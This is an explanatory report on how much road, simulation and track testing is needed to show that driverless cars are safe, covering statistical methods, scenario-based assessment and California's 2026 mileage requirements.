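The benchmark is also less certain than it appears in the formulas. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also counted deaths on motorcycles, where the rate is about 20 times higher. Excluding motorcycles would lower the benchmark and raise the number of miles a company needs to drive to meet it.

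### What one death does to the calculation

A test need not end at the first death, but each death makes it longer. The chance of at most one failure is

e^(−rn) × (1 + rn)

and this falls to 5% when rn is 4.74 instead of 3. One death therefore raises the requirement from about 252 million miles to 400 million. Two deaths raise it to 530 million and three to 650 million.

A death early in a fleet's driving is an especially bad sign. About 11% of fleets as dangerous as human drivers would have a death in their first 10 million miles, compared with about 1% of fleets ten times safer. A company can honestly blame such a death on bad luck, but a regulator would need many more miles of driving to be sure.

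Extending the test after each death also weakens it. Suppose a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers passes if it drives 252 million miles without a death, or, if it has one, reaches 400 million without a second. The extension raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second death raises it to 9.4%. To keep the chance within 5%, the regulator can set the stages in advance and divide the 5% among them. With two stages at 2.5% each, the company would need 310 million miles with no deaths, or 468 million with at most one.

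### Minor crashes as a stand-in for deaths

Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a regulator can measure their rate within months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use RAND's terms for two kinds of safety measure. Lagging indicators record actual harm, such as the number and severity of accidents. Leading indicators, such as near misses and disengagements, are meant to predict harm, but it is difficult to establish how well they do so.

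Using injury crashes to estimate deaths is misleading if the human ratio of 43 injury crashes per death does not hold for the ADS. Suppose an ADS has 10 injury crashes per 100 million miles, about 80% fewer than human drivers. At the human ratio, it would cause 0.23 deaths per 100 million miles. At one death for every eight injury crashes, it would cause 1.25, slightly more than human drivers. In either case, the ADS would pass a test based on injury crashes after a few million miles. Telling the two cases apart would take far more driving or a close look at how severe the crashes were.

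A record that lumps different failures together causes a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor, a separate system that checks the driving software's decisions and steps in when one looks dangerous. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. If the log recorded only the number of failures, an assessor couldn't rule out that all four were missed dangers. The paper shows mathematically that an assessor who tries to allow for this by using the coarse record cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

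Trends in disengagements are even weaker evidence. Some researchers fit curves to the number of disengagements per mile and project the decline forward. Zhao and colleagues warn that such models sometimes make seriously wrong predictions, especially for highly reliable software. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A company could fix hundreds of these rare faults but leave one common fault in place, and the fixes would make almost no difference to safety.

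### Starting from what is already known

RAND's calculation uses only a car's mileage. But companies also test a car's parts, run simulations and add safety monitors before putting it on the road, and it seems wasteful to disregard that work.

Aviation faced the same question in the 1990s. Its rules required catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that no practical amount of test operation could demonstrate this. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of statistical proof that software meets the figure. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini recommended combining test results with earlier evidence using Bayesian reasoning,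 which starts with a probability based on what is already known and revises it as new evidence comes in.

The weak point of a full Bayesian calculation is that it requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds to specify them all. If the assessor fills the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, the result may depend more on the curve than on the driving data. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this because it requires only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, then uses the least favorable set of probabilities consistent with them.

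Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's first question. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary car designs backed by equally good evidence:

1. 900 of the designs are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method assumes that the other 100 are only just worse than human drivers, because much worse cars would soon give themselves away by killing someone.
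2. Every design drives 69 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a design has a 47% chance of no deaths, so about 47 of the 100 bad designs still have clean records. So do about 893 of the 900 good ones.
3. Of the 940 designs with clean records, 893 are good, which is 95%.

A company with this starting confidence therefore needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor begins with only 10% confidence, there are 900 bad designs to rule out, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues' method can require more or fewer miles than RAND's, depending on the evidence gathered before the road test.

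The reduction in test miles is justified only if the 90% confidence is justified. Being 90% sure that an untested car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a very strong belief, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company that would benefit. The method doesn't remove this problem, but it puts the belief into one sentence that a regulator can challenge.

A death also raises the required mileage far more under this method. After a single death, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the ordinary formula requires about 435 million. The least favorable assumption becomes that the good cars are almost perfect. A good car would then hardly ever kill anyone, so the death suggests that this car is one of the bad ones.

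### New software and new cities

Makers update their software often, and miles driven before an update may not count as evidence that the new version is safe. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that statistical methods normally treat any change to the car or its surroundings as invalidating past evidence. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, spread evenly over ten software versions. If only the latest version's 20 million miles count, they show only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 13 times the human rate. Counting all 200 million miles lowers that limit to 1.5 per 100 million.

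Counting the miles driven by every version of a car is reasonable only if no later version was more dangerous than an earlier one. A later version can be more dangerous even when its driving software has improved. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages. They let each version drive until it crashed, then replayed the trips with a safety monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. With further training, the network sometimes crashed less often on its own but more often with the monitor, because the remaining crashes were kinds the monitor couldn't prevent.

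Suppose the software creates 100 dangerous situations in a million miles and the monitor handles 99 of them, leaving one crash. If training cuts the dangerous situations to 20 but the monitor can handle only 17 of those, there are three crashes. The study shows that a company can't assume the whole car is safer because its driving software is. The simulated car was primitive, so the study does not show how often safer software leads to more crashes on real roads.

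Moving to a new city raises the same issue. Zhao and colleagues supposed that a car had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous in the next city, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version.

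The 170 million miles is more than the 69 million the car needed originally, because the 69 million figure was based on 90% confidence that the car was extremely safe, whereas for the new city the assessor has only 80% confidence that it is no worse than before. In the least favorable case, the car was extremely safe in the first city but is slightly worse than a human driver in the second, and no amount of driving in the first city can rule that out.

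Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found that miles driven by an old version always help the case for a new one if the assessor is confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. That confidence might be justified if the maker adds an independent emergency brake and changes nothing else. It is harder to justify for a retrained neural network, given what Terrosi and colleagues found, or for a move from Phoenix to Boston.

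### Raising a fleet limit in steps

A regulator can also ask only whether the cars are likely to get through the next few months without a serious crash. If so, it can allow that much driving and use the results to decide on the next step. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much further driving the cars' record supports at each step, an amount they call the confidence horizon.

In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car's accident rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometers, which is low enough to ignore during a short trial. The decision maker wants at least a 90% chance of no accidents in the next step. Under the least favorable assumptions, each step can then be three times as long as all the driving so far:

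| Period | Cars | Car-months driven by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months, or a larger fleet could run for less time.

The factor of three comes from similar reasoning. Imagine 100 designs, of which 80 are safe and 20 have a dangerous fault. Faults that show up quickly end the trial early, and very rare ones hardly matter, so the worst case lies in between. Suppose each faulty design has a 60% chance of getting through the first period without an accident. Twelve of them do, which leaves 92 designs including the safe ones. In a next period three times as long, about nine of those twelve will have an accident. That is about 10% of the 92, so the chance of no accidents is about 90%. If the decision maker wanted a 95% chance,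 the same 80% starting confidence would justify a next period shorter than the driving already done.

A regulator that limits the number of cars would also need to control how fast the fleet grows, or else set the limit in miles, because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If each step can cover five times as many miles as all past driving, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year can run for five more, but a fleet that adds cars at a steady rate can run for only about another year and a half.

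One serious accident wipes out the confidence built up in this way. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, because a car that met its target of less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometers would be very unlikely to have one in its first 100,000. But a car that exactly met the target would have about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometers, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. The method doesn't help a regulator decide how to respond to an accident that late. Ordinary statistics can help, but only after several hundred million kilometers, by which time the fleet will probably have gone through many software versions.

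## Can simulation and track tests stand in for road miles?

Most road miles provide little evidence about the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) because nothing dangerous happens in them. In a simulator or on a test track, engineers can go straight to dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a driver running a red light. But to convert the share of these tests that end in a crash into a crash rate for real streets, they need to know how often each situation occurs there and whether the car would behave the same way.

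### From recorded traffic to one risk figure

The usual method is scenario-based assessment. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who work at the Dutch research organization TNO, and Betschinske and colleagues describe versions of it that come down to five steps:

1. Record ordinary traffic, and add crash reports.
2. Sort the recordings into scenario types, such as "another car cuts in", and describe each type by a few numbers, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them.
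3. Estimate how many times per hour of driving each type occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), and how those numbers vary.
4. Run the ADS through the whole range of each scenario, usually in simulation, and count the crashes.
5. For each scenario, multiply the frequency by the chance of a crash and by the severity of the crash, then add up the results.

The invented figures below use the chance of a death as the measure of severity.

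| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a crash each time | Chance that a crash kills someone | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 4 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 200 | 40 |
| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Total | | | | 95 |

American city driving at 20 miles per hour causes about 200 deaths per billion hours, so this ADS appears to be twice as safe as human drivers. Suppose the engineers forgot about people pushing bicycles across unlit roads. The car meets one every 1,000 hours, hits one in 1,000 of them, and kills one in five of those it hits. That adds 200 deaths per billion hours, raising the total from 95 to 295 and making the car more dangerous than human drivers. The missing scenario adds only 7% more crashes but more than triples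 the deaths. Leaving out a scenario can only make the total too low.

### Scenarios that nobody recorded

The zero-failure formula also applies to recording. To be 95% sure of recording an event that happens once in 1,000 hours on average, engineers need 3,000 hours of recordings, which is feasible. An event that happens once in a million hours would add the same 200 deaths if the car crashed every time it occurred, but recording it would take 3 million hours, or 60 million miles at 20 miles per hour. That is a fifth of the driving needed to test the death rate directly.

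Recording is at least easier to share than testing, because ordinary cars with human drivers can do it and the results stay valid when a company updates its software. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that let users search several scenario databases as if they were one, and that are developing measures of how well a chosen set of scenarios covers an ODD. These measures don't determine how much coverage is enough, and Betschinske and colleagues found no threshold in the literature. They also warn that more data will not help if the collection method is flawed. For example, cars that record only in daylight will miss cyclists on unlit roads at night.

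The frequencies may also be wrong for the car being tested. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), de Gelder's original case study took them from experienced human drivers following a prescribed route. An ADS that brakes earlier than people or hesitates at junctions will create situations that human drivers rarely meet.

Simulation can give very different crash estimates even for a common, well-recorded scenario. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation*, used two statistical methods to estimate the distribution of speeds and gaps in 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways. When they ran the same simulated driver through cut-ins drawn from each distribution, one method gave a crash probability roughly 40 times higher than the other. Crashes happen in extreme cases, where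 gaps are tiny and speed differences are large. The recordings contain few such cases, and the two methods estimate their distribution differently. Without a true value to compare with, the researchers could not say which estimate was better. In the table above, multiplying the cut-in row alone by 40 would raise it from 5 deaths to 200 and reverse the conclusion.

### Making danger common and then correcting for it

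Simulated miles are cheap, but a simulator that copies real traffic also copies its lack of incident. Importance sampling deals with this by making dangerous cases much more common in the test than on the road, then giving each crash less weight to make up for it:

crash probability = average over all runs of (1 for a crash, 0 for none) × (natural probability of the case ÷ its probability in the test)

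Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close. The tester runs 2,000 simulated cut-ins and makes half of them dangerous. The car crashes in 20 of the dangerous ones and in none of the others. Each dangerous case is 5,000 times more common in the test than on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 20 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 2,000, or two crashes per million cut-ins. Simulating natural traffic would have taken about 10 million runs to produce 20 crashes.

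The correction is mathematically sound if two conditions hold. First, every case that could cause a crash must have some chance of appearing in the test, because weighting can't account for crashes the test could never produce. Second, the assumed probability of each case in real traffic must be right. If the estimate assumes that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close but the real figure is one in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate.

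Some test methods look for crashes without estimating how common they are. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) built scenarios from real crashes in China and used a search algorithm to find the versions in which Apollo, Baidu's driving software, crashed or nearly crashed. The search covered 97% of the crash cases in those scenarios. Engineers can use the results to fix faults, but a regulator could not compare them with a benchmark because they don't include a crash rate.

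### Training traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling is much harder for a whole drive because dozens of road users make a new choice every fraction of a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents the best-known solution, a neural network that controls the surrounding cars and learns when a dangerous maneuver would make the test most informative. Ordinary training failed because useful moments were too rare among the harmless ones, so the researchers deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

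In simulated 400-meter runs on a two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and about once in 300 in the trained traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Measuring the rate to within 30% took about 190 million runs in natural traffic, enough for about 30 crashes, and an average of 91,000 runs in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

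The team then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source ADS, on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Measuring its crash rate took 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban track. With natural traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million runs. These results explain the paper's claim that its method is a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. But the method only speeds up measuring the crash rate in the simulated world. It doesn't make that world more realistic, and the study varied only the road layout and other vehicles' movements, not the weather.

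### A driving exam and a crash rate

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed independent test for regulators. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into something like a driving exam and a measurement of the crash rate. The exam puts the car through scenarios at several levels of difficulty. When another vehicle cuts in front, the difficulty depends on how hard the car must brake compared with what human drivers did in recordings. The exam leaves out cases that need almost no reaction and those in which no driver could avoid a crash.

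In *Part II* (2026), the team tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated Mcity. The car drove each case three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Some of the results were:

| Skill | Cases | Ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Making a left turn across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
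| Another car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

The team estimated Autoware's crash rate by running it for about 3,500 laps in randomized traffic. The result was one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that the exam was not designed to find. At one roundabout, the car froze if another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

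Nobody can test every possible gap and speed, so the exam's 95% confidence level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The bug that makes a car freeze only when another vehicle is in one precise position breaks this assumption, and Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't hold in general.

Autoware crashed so often that importance sampling was hardly necessary to measure its crash rate. At one crash every 330 miles, about 10,000 miles of natural simulated traffic would have produced 30 crashes. A regulator would use the method on cars that crash far less often, and for those cars the only check here of the method's results against natural traffic is the simulation in the *Nature* paper.

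The two studies also imply very different crash rates for Autoware at Mcity. The 2023 figures work out to about one crash per 700,000 runs in natural traffic. Even if each run covered only a tenth of a mile, the 2026 crash rate per mile would be about 200 times higher. Both the software and the simulated traffic changed between the studies, so a regulator couldn't tell from the crash rates alone which change was responsible. A limit on simulated crashes would therefore have to specify the simulator.

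### Do simulated people behave like people?

A simulator whose drivers never make mistakes would produce hardly any crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore make each simulated driver occasionally and briefly overlook a nearby vehicle. They adjust how often each kind of error occurs until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

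Because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, this agreement shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to a driverless car, for instance by swerving around it when it hesitates. In the exam, the car that cuts in keeps a constant speed whatever the ADS does, which makes the test easier to repeat on a track.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how road users behave and move, and in how often events occur. It proposes finding real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, though crash records contain little information about the far more common cases in which someone reacted in time.

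### Can a simulator test a car's eyesight?

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware's decisions without its perception software by giving the ADS the true position of every object. A car that made perfect decisions but could not see pedestrians in the dark would have passed. The alternative is to simulate what the cameras, radar and laser sensors would pick up, but Betschinske and colleagues judge that models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings are not yet accurate enough to replace real-world testing completely.

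Companies commonly test new software by replaying real sensor recordings to it, which could spare them from repeating all their road tests after each update. This stops working if the company changes or moves a sensor, because the old recordings no longer match what the car would see. The recorded traffic also can't react to the new software, so if the software brakes where the old version didn't, the other cars carry on as before.

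### When to believe a simulator

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce failures that would not happen on a real road (false alarms) or miss failures that would (false confidence). Engineers can expose false alarms fairly easily by repeating the failed case on a track. False confidence is worse for a regulator because nobody knows which of the thousands of passed cases to repeat.

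The natural way to check a simulator is to run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare the results. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles, compares the paths that vehicles took in two kinds of test, using several measures, including correlation and size of error. It concludes that the platform is highly credible. But tests with similar paths can still have different outcomes. If a simulated car stops 30 centimeters short of a pedestrian and the real car needs 50 centimeters more to stop, the paths are almost identical, but only the real car hits the pedestrian.

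Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Nearly all reported some check, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure (sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). The reviewers caution that even using several kinds does not show which differences change a test's result. The most useful figure for a regulator would be how often the simulator and the real car produce the same pass-or-fail result, especially in cases the car barely passes.

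*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing simulation models and finds that they rely largely on the supplier's own reports. The frameworks also assess each model separately, although a driving simulator combines many. A tire model and a camera model may each be accurate enough alone, but their errors can add up.

Lawmakers have started to treat simulators as needing approval themselves. The EU regulation on automated driving sets criteria for judging results from virtual tests (EUR-Lex). The UN rules of June 2026 require virtual tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). An amendment proposed during the drafting called for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

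### What a test track adds

A track test uses the real car, including its sensors, brakes and tires, and can repeat a situation too dangerous to stage on a public road. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving at Mcity. A dummy car turned left across its path, and a dummy child crossed the road in front of it. Both dummies rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The researchers didn't need access to Tesla's software, so a regulator could run the same test without the maker's cooperation.

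The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind. Ten passes are weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers presented the result as showing that the test was practical, not as an assessment of the car. Track tests are slow and expensive, so the number of cases will always be small. Betschinske and colleagues add that tracks are much simpler than real streets, that several moving dummies are hard to coordinate precisely, and that testers cannot repeat the weather.

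Virtual traffic avoids some of these limits. In another test at Mcity, a real Lincoln running Autoware braked for a virtual car that had run a red light, but still hit it. Tests like this add real braking and steering to the simulation without endangering anyone. The researchers again gave the car the positions of other vehicles directly, although the track's equipment can also insert virtual cars into its camera images.

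The best use of a track may be to check the simulator. If a few dozen track tests match the simulator's predictions, its results for the thousands of cases that nobody can stage become more believable.

### Tuning to the test

Any published list of tests, such as the fixed urban scenarios in EU law, gives makers a reason to perfect those scenarios and neglect others. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by randomizing the traffic on every lap, so a maker can't prepare for one sequence of events. But the Mcity layout stays the same and the simulator is open-source, so a maker could still practice on both. That practice is harmless if it improves the car's driving on all roads, which a regulator could check by adding a layout the maker has never seen and comparing the scores.

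As another safeguard, a European Commission proposal for the UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have assessors pick scenarios for their own confirmatory tests after considering the system's description and the claims in its safety case. They could run these tests virtually if the simulator was capable of it, but an assessor who uses the maker's simulator will not discover the simulator's errors.

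### Pass marks for a regulator

Op den Camp and de Gelder propose residual risk, the total from the five steps above, as an important measure for approval because officials can explain it to politicians and the public. Regulators could judge it by positive risk balance or GAMAB. For specific rules, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer would submit a table of every test and whether the vehicle passed, with an account of how well the tests cover the ODD. Op den Camp and de Gelder acknowledge that the reference values are still missing for many scenarios.

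Betschinske and colleagues start from ISO 21448, which uses the zero-failure distance as its validation target. The standard's worked example uses a confidence level of only about two-thirds, and raising it to 99% would more than quadruple the distance. The standard doesn't require a particular level, so a regulator who adopts the formula still has to choose one.

Testers can replace a target for harm with a target for the behavior that leads to it. Suppose the acceptance criterion for needless braking is one injury in 10 million miles. If another car is close behind one time in 10, that car fails to stop one time in 20, and one collision in five injures someone, then one needless stop in 1,000 causes an injury. The car may brake needlessly once every 10,000 miles. Showing that it meets this target with 95% confidence takes 30,000 miles without a needless stop, compared with 30 million miles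 without an injury. The reduction in test miles depends entirely on the three fractions. If drivers behind a driverless taxi fail to stop one time in five, the target is four times too lenient.

The evidence can also be split among road driving, simulation and track tests. For example, the rate at which a car hits pedestrians who step out in front of it equals how often they step out multiplied by the chance that the car fails to avoid them. Road recordings can provide the first number, and simulation and track tests can provide the second. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, their product has at least 95% confidence. However, Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the ten methods they reviewed could fully replace road driving, partly because checking that the scenarios are complete requires road data.

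Some hazards are so rare that a maker may want to leave them untreated. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers a tree falling in a traffic jam on a German motorway, estimates that this hazard arises about six times in a billion hours, and accepts it as part of the residual risk. That is reasonable for one hazard, but if every such event killed someone, 33 equally rare hazards would use up the 200 deaths per billion hours in the earlier example. A regulator who allows these exceptions therefore needs to keep a running total of their risk.

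## Why does California require 50,000 miles, and is it enough?

California requires a company to drive 50,000 miles on the state's public roads at each of two testing stages before it can deploy a driverless car. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which adopted the requirement on April 28, 2026, treats the distance as a sign that a company has enough experience to apply, and judges safety separately. The requirement can't prove that a car is safe, because an automated driving system would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

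### From a safety driver to paying passengers

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver in the driver's seat, then tests without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles. The exact mileage requirements are in the DMV's two *Order to Adopt* documents, one for the testing rules and one for the deployment rules.

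| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Miles without a driver, before driverless deployment | Miles before changing a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Only miles driven by the automated driving system (ADS) count. A low-speed vehicle, such as a campus shuttle, has a top speed above 20 but no more than 25 miles per hour. A heavy truck is a goods vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds or more. California had banned self-driving trucks of this class until these rules.

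A driverless taxi therefore needs 100,000 test miles in total, and a driverless truck needs a million. The maker of a car that always requires someone in the driver's seat, such as a Level 3 car, skips the driverless stage and can apply for deployment after 50,000 miles with a safety driver.

Members of the public may ride in a test car only if nobody pays. To charge fares, a taxi company needs both a deployment permit from the DMV and permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which approved the expansion of Cruise's and Waymo's driverless taxis in August 2023. A company that delivers only goods doesn't need the commission's permission.

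### Which miles count

Light vehicles must drive all of their minimum miles in California. A company may submit its record from other states as extra evidence, but one that had driven 10 million miles in Phoenix would still have to drive the full minimum in California. The DMV's reason is that these vehicles will drive on local streets and in city centers, and that places like San Francisco are unusually complex.

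Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage in other states, leaving at least 100,000 to drive in California. The legal blog Inside Global Tech puts the total for a driverless truck at 200,000 miles in California. To count miles from elsewhere, a company must give the DMV the same crash and failure reports that testing in California would require, and the roads must be the same or comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable roads as similar in type, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings.

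Treating cars and trucks differently makes sense, since freeways in Texas and California are more alike than streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. But 50,000 miles is too few to show that a car is safe in a new city. The requirement mostly ensures that the car has at least been driven on the local streets.

### Changes that require more miles

A company that already has a driverless testing permit or a deployment permit must do more testing before it makes any of seven changes:

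- moving to a different SAE automation level
- driving on a new type of road
- raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- driving in a new area
- changing the days or hours of operation
- lifting or altering a restriction in the permit, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain
- adding a new make or model of vehicle

For a light vehicle, each later application requires 25,000 miles. The DMV asks for half the original distance because the company has already submitted a full safety case, and the new application builds on it. The distance is the same whether a taxi company wants to add one suburb or all of Los Angeles.

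New software is not one of the seven changes that require more test miles. A taxi company that wants to run until midnight instead of ten o'clock has to drive another 25,000 miles, but a company that replaces its driving software and keeps the same cars, streets and hours does not. The DMV does record the software version when a company applies for a testing permit, so that it can trace problems to a particular version. But a deployment permit has no expiry date, so a company that makes none of the seven changes could rewrite its software many times without having to drive another test mile. Statistically, this is backwards, because retraining a neural network is a stronger reason to doubt that the old miles still apply than changing the closing time.

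### Where the number came from

The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which accompanied the first draft of the rules in April 2025, explains that the DMV based the 50,000 miles on testing data from companies that had already received driverless testing permits. It chose 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles because their routes are more limited. For trucks, it based the 500,000 miles on the distances that truck companies had driven in other states, and took into account trucks' longer routes and higher speeds.

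The DMV says its experience shows that a company that has driven 50,000 miles has "demonstrated sufficient experience to apply". Its explanation includes no crash rate or comparison with human drivers. The DMV also says it will not rely on the minimum alone and decides each case on the whole application.

Basing the minimum on past approvals is reasonable, because a much higher figure would have shut out companies the DMV had judged ready, and a much lower one would have kept nobody out. But the minimum is useful only if those approvals were sound. The DMV had approved Cruise, then suspended its driverless permits in 2023.

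The DMV bases its decision on a broader test. It must approve a complete application for deployment if the company's testing satisfies it that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so the officials who read the application have to judge whether the risk is acceptable. San Francisco's transportation authority doubted that the DMV had enough staff for this, because a safety case often runs to hundreds of pages and the fees are small (a deployment application costs $3,275). The final rules let the DMV consult outside experts but don't require it to.

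### What 50,000 crash-free miles would show

Suppose a company finishes the driverless stage without a crash. By the zero-failure formula, it has shown with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than once in about 16,700 miles (50,000 divided by three). A human-driven vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once in 300,000 miles, so the company's cars could still crash up to 18 times as often as human drivers.

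A clean record over this distance hardly separates good cars from bad ones:

| Crash rate of the cars, compared with human drivers | Chance of 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 98% |
| The same | 85% |
| Ten times | 19% |
| Eighteen times | 5% |

The test shows almost nothing about the risk of deaths. A car a thousand times as deadly as a human driver would have a 55% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

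The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence about crashes, because the safety driver is there to prevent them. If a car would have hit ten pedestrians but the driver braked in time each time, the company would finish this stage with no crashes on record. The useful information from this stage is how often the driver had to step in, and why.

The rules also don't require the miles to be free of crashes. A company that had three crashes during those miles would still qualify to apply, and the DMV would decide how much the crashes mattered. The 50,000 miles is therefore only half of a validation target, because the rules set a distance but not the result a company must achieve over it.

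Trucks have to drive ten times as far, but they drive where crashes are rarer. Half a million crash-free miles would show that a truck crashes less than once in about 167,000 miles. Texas recorded 47 crashes per 100 million miles on its rural interstates in 2025. Even if each crash involved two vehicles, a vehicle there would crash only about once in a million miles, so a truck could pass with six times the usual crash rate for such roads.

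### San Francisco's case for a million miles

The California DMV took written comments on its draft until June 9, 2025, and held a public hearing in San Francisco the next day. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* lists vehicle and technology makers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transportation agencies among the attendees.

*San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) argues that the mileage minimums "do not offer even the barest assurance of public safety". The agency pointed out that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, so a company could go from its first test with a safety driver to qualifying for driverless deployment in less than two months. Traffic on the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland covers more than 50,000 miles in one three-hour morning peak. The agency asked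 for at least a million miles at each stage.

A million miles would be a real improvement but still a modest test. The table shows the upper limit that each distance could put on the rate, with 95% confidence, if nothing went wrong. The limits are multiples of the national human rate.

| Miles without the event | Rate ruled out | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | Injury crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
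| 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 miles | 18 times human | 118 times human | 5,000 times human |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 miles | 9 times human | 59 times human | 2,500 times human |
| 1 million | 1 in 334,000 miles | 0.9 times human | 6 times human | 250 times human |

SFCTA's figure of a million miles is therefore about the minimum needed to show that a car is in fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, though SFCTA didn't derive it this way. It isn't enough to show that the car injures or kills fewer people.

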